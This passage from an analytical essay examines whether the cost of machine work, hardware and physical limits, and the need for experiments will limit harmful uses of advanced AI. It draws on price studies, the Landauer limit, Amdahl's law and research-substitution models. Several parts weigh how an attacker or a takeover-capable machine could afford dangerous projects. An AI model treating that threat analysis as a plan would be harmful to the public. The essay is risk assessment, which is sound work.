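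Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would work 6,000 hours in total, so the machine work cost $27.50 per human-equivalent hour. That is slightly above the $25 threshold set by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, but less than a fifth of METR's rate of $150 an hour for an engineer. Including Sumner's own time at the same $150 rate, if he worked 12 hours on each of the 11 days, raises the figure to about $31. His guess that the work would have taken three engineers affects the result more. If one could have done it in a year, the machine work cost $82.50 an hour, still well under $150.

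Sumner is hardly neutral, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released. The bill also leaves out the work done after the merge, including 11 rounds of security review and fixing 19 known bugs that the translation introduced.

The job suited machines unusually well. It split into 1,448 files, the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. People had spent years building that suite, so v was close to zero for much of the work. Entries in the NanoGPT contest are also cheap to test, but they need new ideas. This suggests that a project's length is a weaker guide to its price than whether someone can divide it into short tasks with automatic checks. A harmful project of thousands of hours could be affordable if it divides in the same way.

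Sumner writes that he would never have stopped other work for a year to do the translation by hand, and would realistically have gone on fixing bugs one at a time. Cheap machine work therefore allowed a project that would have been too expensive at human wages, rather than saving him three salaries.

### When the computing bill exceeds the payroll

Several executives reported in 2026 that machines cost more than people. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (Rogelberg, 2026). Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April. The company had ranked staff on leaderboards to encourage them to use the tools.

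These statements are about spending per employee, which is not the same as the price of replacing an employee. Suppose an engineer earns $100 an hour and uses $150 of machine work in that time. If the two together produce as much as five unaided engineers, the machine does the work of four engineers at $37.50 an hour each. If they produce as much as one and a half, it does the work of half an engineer, at a rate of $300 an hour. The computing bill is larger than the wage in both cases, but the machine work is cheaper than an engineer's only in the first.

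Catanzaro's team works on applied deep learning, so much of its bill may be for training and testing models, which employees could not do by hand instead. Uber's overrun shows that staff used the tools more than managers had planned. A leaderboard rewards use whether or not it produces anything, so the overrun is weak evidence of what each use costs.

Bills can also understate the cost of machine work. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance whom Rogelberg interviewed, said that fixed subscription fees may not cover what heavy users cost the provider. A firm on such a plan could see its bill jump if the provider starts charging by use, as Lee expects.

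### What the 23% figure measured

Rogelberg supports the executives with a study that she says found automation made economic sense in only 23% of roles where vision is a primary part of the work. In that study, *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked how often a firm would save money by using computer vision for tasks that people do by looking at something, such as inspecting goods. In a passage quoted in *Rethinking The Impact AI Might Have On Work*, they say it would do so for 23% of the wages that US businesses pay for vision tasks, which is a share of wages and not of roles.

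Someone who spends a tenth of her day checking products for damage earns a tenth of her wage from a vision task. If a camera takes over the checking, that tenth counts towards the 23%, but she keeps her job and the other nine-tenths of her work. The study therefore doesn't show what share of jobs a machine could do more cheaply.

The share is so low because adapting a system to each business is expensive, according to an article on the research for Brookings, a think tank in Washington. Machines could technically do 80% of the vision tasks, but many firms would lose money by automating them. Svanberg and colleagues expected automation to spread faster if costs fell quickly or if one provider served many firms. A general model that millions of customers share, and that takes instructions in plain language, is much closer to that second case than the systems they priced. Their percentage is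 now out of date, though adapting and checking a system still cost money, as the power electronics study found.

### Training once and copying

The wages that firms pay have to cover years of schooling, and the prices that AI companies charge eventually have to cover training. If T is the cost of training a model, N the hours of work that all its copies do before a newer model replaces it, and r the running cost of an hour, then the full cost of an hour is

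r + T ÷ N.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $1 an hour. If copies of the model do a million hours of work in total, each hour costs $1,001. At 100 million hours, about what 50,000 people work in a year, the cost falls to $11 an hour, and at 10 billion hours it falls to $1.10. Short product lives raise the hourly cost, because a developer that replaces a model every few months has less time to recover what it spent.

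People cannot spread the energy that goes into their education in this way, and this is the valid part of Sam Altman's comparison between training a model and raising a person. Over a 40-year career of 80,000 working hours, the 17,000 kilowatt-hours of food from the first 20 years of life add 0.21 kilowatt-hours to each hour of work, and the food eaten during the career adds another 0.43. The total of 0.64 kilowatt-hours is not far below the 1 kilowatt-hour that a one-kilowatt machine uses in an hour.

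Each hour of machine work also uses a share of the energy spent on training. Cannell's estimate implied that training on an old chip would take up to 110 million kilowatt-hours. That adds 1.1 kilowatt-hours to each hour of work if spread over 100 million hours, and about 0.01 if spread over 10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, so that share is tiny for popular products.

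According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived as part of what it took to produce a modern person. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the comparison. It is clearly weak because models learn from what humans have written, so any energy counted for human history should be counted for the models too. Also, children would eat whether or not anyone planned to employ them later, while a company that decides not to train a model saves all the electricity the training would have used.

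How much T limits harm depends on who pays it. A customer who rents a model pays part of T in the price, while someone who downloads a model its developer has released publicly pays none of it, only the cost of running the model and checking its work.

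## How much cheaper could machine work become?

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a machine able to do a person's work would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run. They gave only a 16% chance that the cost would fall below $25 an hour by 2043, even if researchers had by then found the right algorithms and a fast way to train them. If they are right, machines will probably not undercut human labour for decades, as step 4 claims. Their estimate depends on how much computation the work needs and how cheap computation can become, and there is now some evidence about both.

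### Where the 16% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from earlier estimates that a brain does about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. They multiply these by 1,000 because researchers in one experiment needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single neuron. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and they think it keeps computing whether to fire even while it is silent. Their resulting estimate for the brain is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

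Nvidia's H100, then the newest leading AI chip, ran at about 10^15 FLOP/s in practice. Matching a brain would take 100,000 to a million of these chips, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour. If the cost fell by a factor of 100,000, it would be between $2.50 and $25 an hour.

They expected better chips to supply one or two of the five. Computation per dollar had improved by about 27% a year between Nvidia's previous chip and the H100, and fifteen more years at that pace would give a gain of nearly fortyfold. The rest would have to come from machines that need less computation than a brain. Having no firm view on how much a machine would need, they spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more. Only four of the ten can bring the cost below $25:

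| Computation needed (FLOP/s) | Chance | Hardware gain required | Chance of that gain | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | 10% | 10 times | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10^17 | 10% | 100 times | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^18 | 10% | 1,000 times | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^19 | 10% | 10,000 times | 2% | 0.2% |

The total is 15.6%, but it is sensitive to the cost threshold. In every row, a hardware gain ten times smaller would bring the cost to exactly $25, and counting those cases as successes would raise the total to about 25%.

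The hardware forecast has held up so far. Sharma assumes that hardware performs 10^12 FLOP per joule in 2026, which means 10^15 FLOP/s takes one kilowatt. Epoch AI estimates that a kilowatt of data centre capacity costs 97 cents an hour, so 10^15 FLOP/s now costs about $1 an hour. That is about 40% of the rent assumed in 2023, though the gap is partly because rent includes the owner's profit.

Their estimate of the computation needed looks much too high, at least for some work. Sumner's translation of Bun cost about $27.50 per human-equivalent hour. Even if all that money had gone on chips, at $1 an hour for each 10^15 FLOP/s, it would have bought less than 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is under 1/3,000 of their lowest figure for a brain. They had allowed for this, writing that if cheap AGI did arrive by 2043, it would almost certainly be because machines needed far less computation than brains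 do. Their 16% forecast also covers nearly all human jobs, so one programming project doesn't settle it, but the project does show that $250,000 is the wrong price for the programming that machines already do.

### The Landauer limit

Energy worried them more than the price of chips, because gains in efficiency eventually run into the laws of physics. The best-known of these barriers is the Landauer limit on erasing a bit of information, which follows from the second law of thermodynamics in a few steps:

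1. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693.
2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2.
3. At temperature T, that means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.
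4. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result discards eight bits, and Forethought allows about two more for the intermediate steps. At ten bits per operation, the limit is 3.5 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, so efficiency could rise by a factor of at most about 3.5 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

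Most of that gap exists because each operation involves many transistors and a lot of wire. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts the energy for one transistor to switch once at about 10^-17 joules, only 3,500 times the Landauer limit. A chip that does 10^13 operations per joule uses as much energy on each operation as 10,000 such switches.

The limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which never erases its intermediate results, could in principle use less energy, but Takahashi is unsure when anyone will have one.

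The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figure of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. At that rate, a 20-watt brain would have 2 × 10^-20 joules for each operation, but erasing ten bits at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-20 joules. So a brain cannot be doing that many ordinary 8-bit operations. The figure makes sense only as the rate a computer would need to imitate neurons, not to do a person's job.

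### How far can ordinary chips go?

Ordinary chips will stop well short of the Landauer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far they can get. CMOS is the kind of transistor circuit in nearly all present processors. It uses most of its energy on switching transistors and on charging the wires between them, so the energy of one operation is roughly

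E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy lost when a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches an operation needs. Each switch also charges at least one wire. C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre takes up per volt), L is its length and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues put Q between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, well above the Landauer limit, because a transistor that holds its bit too weakly makes errors. They put N between 30 and 3,000, and V between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, down from about 0.7 today.

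Drawing values at random from these ranges gave them a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. They assume a 16-bit operation needs 16 times the energy, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or about 207 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The estimate leaves out reversible, optical and analogue computing.

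Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years and a tenfold gain about nine. Sandberg used Koomey's law, under which efficiency doubles every 1.57 years and a tenfold gain takes about five years, but Ho and colleagues say that trend held only until about 2000.

An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free, computing would cost one-eleventh as much. A 207-fold gain in energy efficiency would then cut the electricity bill too, making computing about 2,300 times cheaper overall. That estimate is optimistic, because chips will never be free, and it is still less than three and a half of the five orders of magnitude that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were looking for. They were right that chips of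 the present kind could not provide that large a reduction alone.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave machines a lot of room to improve on it. Jacob Cannell disputes this in *Brain Efficiency*. He points out that a bit with only the Landauer energy is as likely to be wrong as right. A reliable bit needs up to one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), about 56 times the Landauer energy.

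Cannell then estimates the minimum power a brain needs. Sending a signal takes roughly the energy of a reliable bit for every nanometre of wire, so signalling along all the brain's fibres needs 0.1 to 1 watt. He treats each incoming signal at a synapse as a multiplication with 8-bit precision, done with a varying amount of charge instead of zeros and ones. Each multiplication takes about 100,000 charged particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across the whole brain. He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, so its efficiency would be within roughly an order of magnitude of the best possible for its size.

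Cannell's minimum depends heavily on the 8-bit precision, because the energy rises exponentially with precision. Measurements he cites average about five bits, which would make his minimum too high for a typical synapse. He answers that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy.

Cannell infers that AI hardware will have used up most of its possible gains by the time it matches the brain. If so, a machine that had just reached human level could not make itself vastly more capable by designing much better chips of the same kind. He thought the graphics processors of 2021 were within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limit. Ho and colleagues later found a similar gap, 207-fold, for the H100.

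Readers who commented on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* mostly questioned whether this matters. One wrote that a machine can be the size of a factory, and that a single power station could run one able to overpower humanity even if it were no more efficient than a brain. Another recalled the comparison that birds may use less energy per mile than jets, but jets fly faster and carry passengers. The same reader said Cannell had conceded that energy was not a tight constraint on early AGI, though he expected it to become a larger share of the cost.

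This is a strong reply on the question of harm, because the electricity for a machine that only matched the brain's efficiency would cost very little compared with a salary. Cannell himself expects AGI in data centres to take most of the better-paid intellectual jobs. His argument therefore counts against a sudden leap in hardware but gives little support to step 4.

### The room left in software

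Better software lets a machine do the same work with fewer operations, so limits on the energy each operation uses don't apply to these gains. Researchers often count them as increases in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Doubling a program's efficiency counts the same as doubling the hardware.

Forethought suggests that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP and that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need 100,000 times less compute, a gain of five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution did not select for the best possible way to learn. Its estimate of 12 is the middle of the resulting range of 9 to 15.

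Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and the second part of the sum is little more than a guess. The calculation also concerns training, and a model that learns from far less data is cheaper to train but may cost just as much to run. We can safely conclude only that nobody has found a nearby limit for software like the one for chips.

### How fast are prices falling?

Past prices are better evidence about the next few years than theoretical limits are. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what each model cost to run on standard tests. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score on hard science questions and competition mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software faults, is based on only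 13 data points, and its margin of error includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

They attribute about a threefold gain each year to better software. To isolate this gain, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profits low, and then removed the effect of hardware costs, which fell by about 30% a year. For the science questions, software made models 3.2 times cheaper each year, hardware 1.4 times and shrinking profit margins about 1.2 times, for a combined 5.3 times. They also cite a study of energy use that suggests slower progress. It found a 3.1-fold gain on fixed hardware between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year if that period covers two full years.

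Epoch AI (2026) reports an even faster fall, by a factor of 13 in a year, while Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a far slower one. Zhu's index tracks listed prices per token across the market, adjusted for model capability. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (uncertainty range 10% to 59%), and did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but had usable data on only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate.

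The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Zhu measures the whole market, while the others look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, as a buyer or an attacker with one job in mind would. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's own data fell by only about 37% to 57% a year. The studies also cover different periods and use different tests. Models may have seen some test questions during training, which would make cheap new ones look more capable than they are. When Zhu excluded six suspect tests, the estimated fall dropped to about 29% a year.

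The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to a project that would cost $1 million today:

| Yearly fall in price | Source | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 times | Epoch AI | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues, high | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, low | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 40% | Zhu | $600,000 | $360,000 |
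| 30% | Cheaper hardware alone | $700,000 | $490,000 |

At the higher rates, a budget too small for a harmful project this year would cover it within a year or two, while at Zhu's rate it might remain too small for most of a decade. But the higher rates can't last indefinitely. A tenfold fall in cost every year would use up Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude from software, plus the 207-fold gain in chips, in about 14 years.

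### Why the hardest tasks cost more

While the price of a fixed ability was falling, the cost of running the best available model rose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on their three tests. Yet *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026.

The price of a token can fall while the cost of answering a question rises, because that cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. Suppose a model in 2023 charged $30 per million tokens and answered a question with 1,000 tokens, which cost 3 cents. A later model charges 50 cents per million, but makes five attempts at the question and uses 100,000 tokens on each. Its 500,000 tokens cost 25 cents, about eight times as much, although each token is 60 times cheaper.

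The best models are also often larger, so each token needs more computation. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports listed input prices ranging from one cent to $150 per million tokens. An extreme case is OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles.

Ord expected these rising bills to slow the use of AI. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts that models often manage harder tasks by producing longer outputs, but adds that such tasks often need more steps anyway. A larger bill therefore doesn't have to mean a higher cost per hour of human work replaced. If it costs $1 to have a model do a job that takes a person ten minutes, and $12 to have its successor do one that takes two hours, both cost $6 per hour of human work replaced.

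How much progress depends on higher spending also varies by subject. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science questions rose only about half as fast when they held spending constant. Holding spending constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming. After about three months, a model costing 10 cents to run on the mathematics test did as well as one that had cost a dollar.

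An attacker who needs the newest abilities has to pay a high price, but one who can wait a few months may pay a small fraction of it. High costs at the frontier delay the harm a patient attacker could do, but don't rule it out.

### When chips are scarce

The rent for a chip can stay far above the cost of running it. In May 2023, the lowest price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found for an hour on an H100 was $4.76. They estimated that the chip and its electricity cost at least $1 an hour over five years, and that the electricity, with cooling, cost about 10 cents. The customer was paying up to about five times the combined cost of the chip and electricity, and nearly 50 times the cost of the electricity alone. The chip's price also included a large profit for its maker. Ho and colleagues note that the cost of the power a chip uses was becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing one more chip,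 before the maker's markup.

More efficient software doesn't necessarily make chips cheaper to rent. Suppose an hour on a chip costs its owner $1 and does work that a firm would otherwise pay people $5 to do. Better software doubles the work done in that hour, so the hour is now worth $10 to the firm. If chips are plentiful, competition between owners keeps the rent near $1, and the cost of the work halves. If firms want more chips than exist, they can bid the rent up towards $10, in which case the work costs about as much as hiring people and the chip's owner keeps almost all the benefit of the better software.

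More efficient chips have the same effect. They cut the owner's electricity bill, but the rent depends on what customers will pay, and it falls only when owners have more chips to rent out or customers want fewer. Factories for advanced chips take years to build, so a shortage can outlast several improvements in software. The flat prices Zhu found in early 2026 are consistent with a shortage, but list prices alone aren't enough to tell whether a shortage caused them.

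Scarcity could therefore hold the price of machine work near human wages for years, even if the work cost a tenth as much to provide. Step 4 would then be true in the market, but that would give only weak protection against harm. An attacker may value a particular result far more than an ordinary hour of labour and outbid other customers. A government with its own chips needs to pay only for power and upkeep, if it is willing to give up the rent the chips could earn. A thief running a model on someone else's chips doesn't pay even for power and upkeep.

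## Do machines face the same limits on research, experiments and data as people?

Cheaper computing allows more thinking, but it doesn't make bacteria divide faster or patients recover sooner. Premise 3, that machines need experiments and data for new knowledge just as people do, could therefore hold even if machine work cost nothing. Its importance depends on how much of a project is spent waiting for results, and on whether a clever enough researcher can manage with fewer results.

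### What thinking can't speed up

In an essay on superhuman AI, Kevin Kelly (2017) repeats the case against "thinkism" that he first made nine years earlier. He observes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. He expects machines to speed up discovery considerably, partly by asking questions that no person would ask, but he rules out an instant leap in which a machine smarter than people appears one day and cures ageing the next. He also puts the chance of a singularity above zero and wants engineers to work on making AI friendly, so he doesn't dismiss the danger altogether.

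In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster progress than Kelly does but accepts most of the same obstacles. He starts from an idea in economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots hardly help. He asks what would similarly limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. Experiments on cells and animals have to wait for biological processes, and scientists often need to run many experiments in sequence, each building on the last. Sometimes the data don't exist, as in particle physics, which has too few measurements to choose between its many theories. He also lists human laws and customs, the laws of physics, and systems too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.

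In a chaotic system, even much more precise measurements extend a forecast by only a limited time. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. That takes ten doublings, or 20 days. A machine that began with measurements a thousand times more precise would gain only another 20 days. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has such limits but argues that people may be nowhere near them. Many plans also don't need a long forecast, because whoever carries them out can watch what happens and adjust.

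The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks AI products face similar delays. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the slow spread of those products through society. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and in 2025 he discussed the reasons with Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, they say that a self-driving car or an agent that books travel has to encounter unusual situations before it can learn to handle them. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects meanwhile. Mistakes also do more harm in some jobs than in others. A reader can ignore an error in a research report written by an AI tool, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake may already have spent the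 money.

High test scores don't refute this view. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their work, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure with a standard test, the less it tends to resemble the complicated work that professionals do. Narayanan told Cotra that it would count against his view if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended tasks, or if simulations were good enough to replace real experience.

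*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies the argument to harm, saying that benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system, even if AI learns to improve itself. Cotra replies that the slowest adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, determine when AI has changed the whole economy, but the first dangerous use could come from whoever is least cautious. Regulation and customers' preferences restrict an airline far more than a criminal. An attacker can also tolerate a failure rate that would ruin a legitimate product, if failed attempts take few resources and don't give him away.

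### How waiting limits the speed of a project

Suppose a project takes ten months, half of it spent on experiments and half on thinking. If the thinking became instant, the project would still take five months, so infinitely fast thinking only doubles its pace. More generally, let e be the share of the time that goes on experiments, s the factor by which thinking speeds up, and x the factor by which the experiments do. Then the whole project speeds up by

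1 ÷ (e ÷ x + (1 − e) ÷ s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The table shows the gain when the experiments take as long as before (x = 1).

| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
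| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Amodei imagines machines that think 10 to 100 times faster than people, and guesses that they could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. That is roughly a tenfold gain, more than the middle row of the table allows. If experiments now take up half of research time, a tenfold gain would also require machines to cut that half to a fifth of its present length. Amodei thinks machines can shorten experiments, but not without limit. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of rounds before they work.

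The formula gives the time for one project, not the number of projects that finish each year. If laboratories run 100 projects that take ten years each, ten finish in an average year. With enough machine researchers and laboratory space to run 1,000 projects, 100 would finish each year, although each would still take ten years. Medicine as a whole would advance much faster, but any particular weapon or vaccine would take as long as before.

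### Fewer and shorter experiments

Running experiments at the same time helps most when none of them depends on another's result. A laboratory with enough equipment can test a thousand chemicals in about the time it takes to test one. Researchers can sometimes run even a sequence of experiments all at once, if they prepare for every possible outcome. If each experiment has two possible results, and each result leads to a different next experiment, a sequence of three takes three rounds when done in order. Running every possible follow-up at the start takes one round but requires seven experiments, and a sequence of ten would require 1,023.

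Good judgement greatly reduces the number of experiments this takes. A researcher who could predict each result with 90% accuracy might run only the ten experiments she expected to need, all at once, and would be right about the whole sequence about one time in three. Otherwise, she would have to go back to the first result she had predicted wrongly. Intelligence can reduce waiting in this way, but not when a later experiment needs something physical from an earlier one, such as a strain of mice that somebody first has to breed.

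Better ideas can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long searches. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that comes from the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks hundreds of discoveries may be possible by connecting what is already known.

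This is good evidence against the strong form of premise 3, in which every advance has to wait for new data. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold gain. We know about CRISPR because it worked. A machine reading the same journals in 1990 would have found many other curious facts about bacteria, most of which led nowhere, and would have needed experiments to find out which were useful.

A better idea for a drug can shorten its clinical trials. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so doctors need very large trials to tell whether it works. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug twice as effective needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. But a side effect that takes five years to appear can't be found in two months, however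 effective the drug is.

### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A complete simulation of a human body, down to its molecules, would run slower than the body. The Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation, for example, ran far more slowly than real brain tissue. Kelly adds that researchers have to check any simplified model against reality, and those checks can go no faster than the real process.

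Researchers rarely need a complete simulation, though. In his first essay on the subject, on The Technium, Kelly made fun of a prediction that a superhuman AI would work out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours, order some by email, and two days later receive parts that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. A program called AlphaFold has since become so good at predicting the shapes of proteins that its creators won a Nobel Prize. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and it can now predict the shape of another protein without a new measurement and without simulating each atom as the protein folds. So the experiments had to come first, as Kelly said, but they didn't have to be repeated for every protein. The prediction that the parts would form a working machine at the first attempt would still need testing.

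The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* explains why simulation works much better for some subjects than for others. A program can become superhuman at chess or Go by playing millions of games against itself, because the simulated board is exactly like the real one. A simulated street contains only what its designers thought of, so a self-driving car trained in one won't be ready for anything they forgot. The essay concludes that simulated data are only as good as the assumptions behind them. That conclusion is too strict for a model like AlphaFold, which found patterns that nobody had written into it, but those patterns still came from measurements.

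### From proofs to patients

How far premise 3 restrains machines depends on how long it takes to find out whether an idea works:

| Field | How researchers test an idea | Typical time for one test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Check the proof | Seconds, if a computer can check it |
| Software | Run the program | Seconds to hours |
| AI research | Train a model and test it | Minutes to months |
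| Cell biology | Grow cells and measure them | Days or weeks |
| Animal research | Treat animals and wait | Months or more |
| Medicine | Treat patients and follow them | Years, sometimes decades |

Mathematical research needs no laboratory. If someone writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step, and a machine that has made a mistake can start again at once. The share e in the formula is then close to zero, and nothing outside the computer limits the pace. The work may still be expensive, because the number of possible proofs grows enormously with their length. But the limits here are money and computing power, and premise 3 adds very little to them.

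A discovery made entirely by thinking could be dangerous. Much of the encryption on the internet is safe only because nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of very large numbers. Such a method may not exist for ordinary computers, but if it does, a machine could find and test it entirely inside a data centre. Finding an unknown flaw in software is a less dramatic discovery of the same kind, and an attacker can often confirm the flaw in seconds on a copy of the program.

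Biology is much slower, partly because experiments take time and partly because the data often lack the facts researchers need. Amodei, who used to measure proteins in the laboratory, recalls that even very large datasets often failed to show which kind of cell a protein came from, or what stage of its life the cell was in. A machine can't recover such facts by thinking longer if nobody recorded them. He therefore imagines a machine that runs a laboratory, designing experiments and inventing better instruments as well as analysing the results. It could control robots or tell people what to do. The cost of its research would then include robots, people and materials as well as computing.

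### Can more machine researchers replace computing power?

AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Its experiments need chips rather than living cells, and many consist of training a model to see whether a change has improved it. Kelly says that inventing new kinds of minds, too, will take data and trial and error as well as intelligence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software is already driving fast progress in AI, and that this progress will probably speed up as machines come closer to doing the research themselves. Developers could then add researchers by running more copies of a model, but the number of chips would grow much more slowly, and the copies would need some of those chips to run.

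Whether this leads to very fast progress depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. Planes and pilots have an elasticity close to zero, because a pilot can't do the work of a plane. If the elasticity is above 1, enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually caps output.

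The usual formula for research output Y, with L researchers and K computing power for experiments, both measured relative to today, is

Y = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity, and both inputs have a weight of one half, so they matter equally at the start. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × K.) The table shows how the pace of research changes when the number of researchers grows and the computing power for experiments stays the same.

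| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as many researchers | 1 million times as many | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 14 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | None |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as the project that was half experiments, where infinitely fast thinking only doubled the pace. The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, to 16 times today's pace at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. Measuring the elasticity as 0.8 with a margin of error of 0.1 would therefore leave the ceiling very uncertain.

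Computing power for experiments matters a great deal if METR's NanoGPT tests are typical. Most runs would have been only about 1.1 to 1.4 times cheaper if the agents' own thinking had been free, because experiments made up most of the cost. A better researcher might have reached the same result with fewer experiments, though, by trying ideas on a small model first, stopping hopeless runs early, or noticing a bug before it ruined a week of training.

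More efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments. If training a model of a given quality takes half as much computation, researchers can train two where they used to train one. This helps only if they don't need larger models. Some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, so researchers may have to repeat their tests at the largest scale their chips allow. If the largest models keep growing, the number of full-sized experiments may not rise at all, however efficient the software becomes. It is hard to tell from past data how much progress came from extra researchers and how much from extra chips, because AI companies have generally added both at the same time. Nobody has yet observed what a million additional researchers would do with a fixed supply of chips.

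Software improvements may also get harder to find. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the example of sorting methods, which improved most between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959. Later methods, such as Timsort in 2002, were only slightly better. One reader of the essay agreed that progress will eventually level off, but expected that to happen far above human ability.

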